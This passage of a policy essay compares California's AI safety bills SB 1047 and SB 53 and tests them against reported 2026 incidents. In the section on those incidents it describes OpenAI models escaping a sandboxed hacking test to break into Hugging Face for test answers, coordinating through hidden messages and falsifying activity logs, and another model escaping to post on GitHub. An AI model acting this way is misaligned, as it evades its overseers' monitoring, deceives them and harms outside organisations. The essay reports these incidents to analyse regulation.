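| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of training compute cost, or 30 per cent for repeat violations, where there is harm or an imminent threat; also damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
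| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency; the attorney general enforces | No new regulator; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces |

The duty that Lessig saw as the core of SB 1047 partly survived in SB 53. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks it. The fine doesn't depend on anyone having been hurt, so SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in this respect. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a company has a defence if it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

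SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in what it requires a framework to contain. SB 1047 would have required a protocol that, if followed, met the duty of reasonable care, while SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it approaches subjects such as testing, security and internal use. A company with a poor approach can comply by describing it accurately and sticking to it. If it weakens the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Because SB 53 has no duty of care or ban on risky releases, most of the dispute over open-weight models ended.

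SB 53's incident reporting requirements are also narrower. SB 1047 would have made a developer report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, theft of the weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls must be reported even if no one has been hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

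### The size test returns

Newsom had objected to choosing models by size, but the law he signed uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of the company's size. The trade groups CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet pointed out that small firms could build dangerous models, and quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on the developer "seem to be generally undesirable". The working group had used the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small firm with an influential model.

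A developer that passes the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year has to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the section on fines doesn't apply to it.

SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047, which Newsom had faulted for lacking adaptability. A state agency would have reset SB 1047's operation counts every year, but under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, starting by January 2027, and the legislature must pass a law to adopt them. SB 53's main duties also do not depend on whether a system handles sensitive data or makes critical decisions.

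So Newsom's complaints about scope apply to SB 53 at least as well as to SB 1047. He might reply that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, because a company covered by mistake only has to publish some documents. That is a fair answer, but it means the burden of the duties mattered more to the veto than he acknowledged in his letter.

### Promises without outside checks

Lessig had named outside audits and whistleblower protection as two ways to turn companies' promises into real obligations. SB 53 does not require audits. A large developer must say how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it does not have to use any.

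The whistleblower protections survive in a reduced form. They cover employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

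An engineer in another department who discovers something alarming is not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The Right to Warn group had complained about this gap, and SB 53 leaves it open for most employees. Outside testers and auditors also lost the protection that earlier drafts had given contractors. The state therefore depends heavily on companies' own reports and on the people in their safety teams, who may be few and easy to identify.

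### How the companies responded

Anthropic supported SB 53 without the reservations it had expressed about SB 1047. It told the legislature in a letter that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety and disclosure to get ahead. It contrasted SB 53 with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". That phrase is harsher than its letter of August 2024, and is an odd description of SB 1047, which left companies to write their own protocols.

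OpenAI resisted SB 53 at first but later changed its position. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. SB 53 grants a small part of this request by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as the state's. OpenAI had also argued for federal regulation in 2024, so a more modest SB 1047 would probably not have won its support.

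OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear in the Assembly committee's list of supporters and opponents, but trade groups kept up the opposition. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet acknowledged improvements but said they would oppose the bill unless it changed further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. For a company just large enough to face the fine, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group whose California arm backed SB 53, put TechNet's and Chamber of Progress's spending on lobbying in Sacramento at about $200,000 each in the first half of the year, across many bills, in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*.

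These reactions give Lessig some support, because part of the industry still opposed enforceable duties after lawmakers had removed the audits, the shutdown rule and the duty of care. But Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 guarded approval and objected to some of its enforcement powers, moved to full support once those parts were gone. The fight over SB 1047 was therefore partly about real burdens, and Lessig was too quick to treat the arguments against them as an excuse for keeping safety optional.

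In his signing statement, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed the model. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version, which required incidents to be reported within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

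## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed

SB 53 faced its first serious test a little over six months after it took effect. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools, described an automated attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

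With OpenAI's permission, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research later investigated the attack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that about 1,200 AI agents had found a place to leave each other hidden messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

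### Disclosure by choice

Lessig had argued that without a law, safety is optional. In 2026, companies could still choose whether to disclose incidents. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had published its own. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of a German website, which the company had not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of their own after OpenAI's announcement, so voluntary disclosure can work, but nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents go unreported.

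OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. It had noticed irregular activity in May, yet METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

There is also some evidence about safety promises, which Lessig's claim covered along with disclosure. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain danger points. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes and justifies them.

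### Why OpenAI did not have to tell the state

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI lost control of its models, but under the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, loss of control or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury". Nobody has reported an injury in the Hugging Face case. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, and no known loss comes near either threshold.

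The clause on deception is harder to rule out. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and does not happen in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore read the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED itself wrote of the models that they "were not told to leave the building". Hidden messages and falsified logs look much like the deception that the law describes.

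The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a company and a regulator could honestly disagree about that. Snow may have decided the case on this point. He also testified before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August. His conclusion was defensible, but the text did not require it.

SB 53 gave the state other ways to learn of the problem. Anyone can report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A report would not have informed the public, because the law exempts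 incident reports from public records requests and the Office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in 2027.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, given the bill's "multiple state pathways". He was not a neutral judge, since he had written the bill and was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress on his AI safety record, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. He had also written SB 53, and had told KQED in July that he still considered it strong.

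"Covered" could mean that OpenAI would have had to report the attack, that an auditor would have examined the company's precautions, or that the attack would not have happened.

Under SB 1047, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident. The California Legislature's final text defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways, two of which fit. One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to attack another company. The other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which fairly describes a test environment that failed to contain the models. The definition did not require an injury, and the reporting clause had no exception for evaluations.

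OpenAI would have had one good argument against reporting. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave, and the company could say that a break-in to find test answers brought no such disaster closer. The attack may have revealed a danger without increasing it. Against that, hundreds of agents without their usual safety filters were active outside OpenAI's control, and that surely raised the risk while it lasted. The bill also told courts to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes. (All this assumes that the models passed the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, which is very likely for leading models in 2026.)

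It is less clear how much earlier the state would have known. The bill's 72-hour reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. If it began when OpenAI linked its test to the Hugging Face attack, the attorney general would have heard at about the same time as everyone else. If the irregular activity in May was enough to start it, he would have heard before the attack began. Reporting would have made a bigger difference in the German website case, assuming it met the definition of an incident, because the public didn't learn of OpenAI's part in it for about four months.

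An auditor might have looked, but not necessarily in time. The yearly audits would have begun in 2026, but the bill set no month, so a company could arguably have waited until December. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until 1 January 2027, so a first audit before July would have relied on whatever counted as best practice in a very young profession. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the profession's pitfalls.

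Still, the audit would have had a wider scope than METR and Redwood's investigation. The bill required a detailed assessment of the developer's compliance and internal controls, and gave the auditor access to unredacted material. OpenAI could not have excluded the quality of its safeguards from the audit. The public would have seen a redacted report.

The case is weakest on whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the bill's amendments in 2024 and is now general counsel of Encode AI, said it would have required companies to take further measures against loss of control. Its duties on cybersecurity and reasonable care would have done so in a general sense. But the bill would probably still have allowed OpenAI to test its model's hacking ability with the filters off. The ban on unreasonably risky use exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and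 such a test is an ordinary way to find out how dangerous a model is. SB 1047 also required developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

The shutdown duty would not have helped much either. OpenAI had to know that its models were attacking Hugging Face before it could decide to stop them, and Hugging Face found out first.

The bill could have worked by deterrence. The attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that led to property damage or theft, even if the loss was far below $500 million. That threat might plausibly have led OpenAI to build a stronger test environment or act sooner on the warning signs in May, but nobody can show that it would have. A former OpenAI employee was more careful, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have "sped up state AI policy by about two years".

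### In defence of the narrower law

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make companies report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a reasonable principle, since an agency that heard about every minor breach would struggle to find the important ones. It is less convincing here, because a developer lost control of its most capable models and they attacked another company.

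Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said that Wiener had also written SB 53, and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so fixing the gap requires a new law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a better case for SB 53. It argues that governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease that problem by producing evidence for later laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's thirteen authors, co-led the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. The report concedes that California must make sure the government receives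 enough information about serious incidents. This is a large concession because the law's main purpose was to produce such information, yet in 2026 the most important evidence came from the victim, the press and the companies' own announcements.

Most of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 declined to comment or didn't reply to Mission Local. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna preferred federal regulation and wanted an institute with power over reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blamed for the incident. He may be right that Congress is the better place for such rules, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law in the two years since the veto.

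### OpenAI and Newsom ask for more

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require stronger security throughout development.

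The proposal was narrow. OpenAI would have limited it to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That closely describes the Hugging Face attack. The proposal would probably not cover another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub. Still, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and initially resisted SB 53, now accepted that the state should set binding rules for work inside its laboratories.

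Newsom moved further. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months", and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. It told state agencies to assess four changes to the law by 16 November:

- placing independent auditors inside the largest developers' laboratories
- having independent organisations verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
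- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control, with the recent cases expressly in mind

Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed. Newsom could reply that he had asked for evidence in 2024, that there was now evidence, and that his veto message never objected to a shutdown requirement. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote his state's AI safety law, rejected that reasoning. He told Mission Local that in national security, "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to ...".

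Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. They go beyond SB 1047, according to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and have outsiders verify their plans for shutting a model down. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

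The shutdown proposal differs most from SB 1047, which required developers to be able to stop their own models and would have made the attorney general ask a court for an order. Johnson (2026) explained in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that under the new plan, state officials could order an immediate shutdown themselves if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The baseline standards would also reverse the feature Lessig liked best, which was that companies wrote their own protocols.

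None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Newsom, whom many people expect to run for president, presented the plan in Washington as a model for Congress. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That article drew on the governor's releases, so the praise it includes from safety advocates is weak evidence of how much opposition the plan will meet.

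### Did California become the backstop?

Lessig correctly predicted that Trump would remove Biden's AI protections. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Under the order, companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 also used, had to inform the federal government and share their safety test results. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Newsom had cited the institute's work in his veto message.

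Trump and his allies in Congress then tried to block state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Replacing state laws before a federal system works risks a period with neither, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned about a later federal proposal.

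The White House still preferred voluntary measures after the summer's incidents. Leading AI executives met Trump in late September and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). This left safety optional at the federal level, as Lessig had feared, whereas SB 1047 would have legally required outside audits from the start of 2026.

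California provided part of the backstop Lessig wanted. SB 53 required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which no federal law did, and New York and Illinois adopted similar laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, while members of Congress who demanded OpenAI's records got little. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, the auditing bill Lessig had endorsed the year before, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

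The backstop was weakest in its checks on what companies did internally. OpenAI had no duty, on the state's reading, to report the Hugging Face attack, and no duty to let anyone investigate it. Even on Newsom's accelerated schedule for the new auditing laws, the state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until December 2027 for part of its work on auditors. SB 1047 would have started sooner and required more, but it would also have been a more likely target for the federal campaign against state laws. By its own terms, it would not have applied where federal law overrode it.
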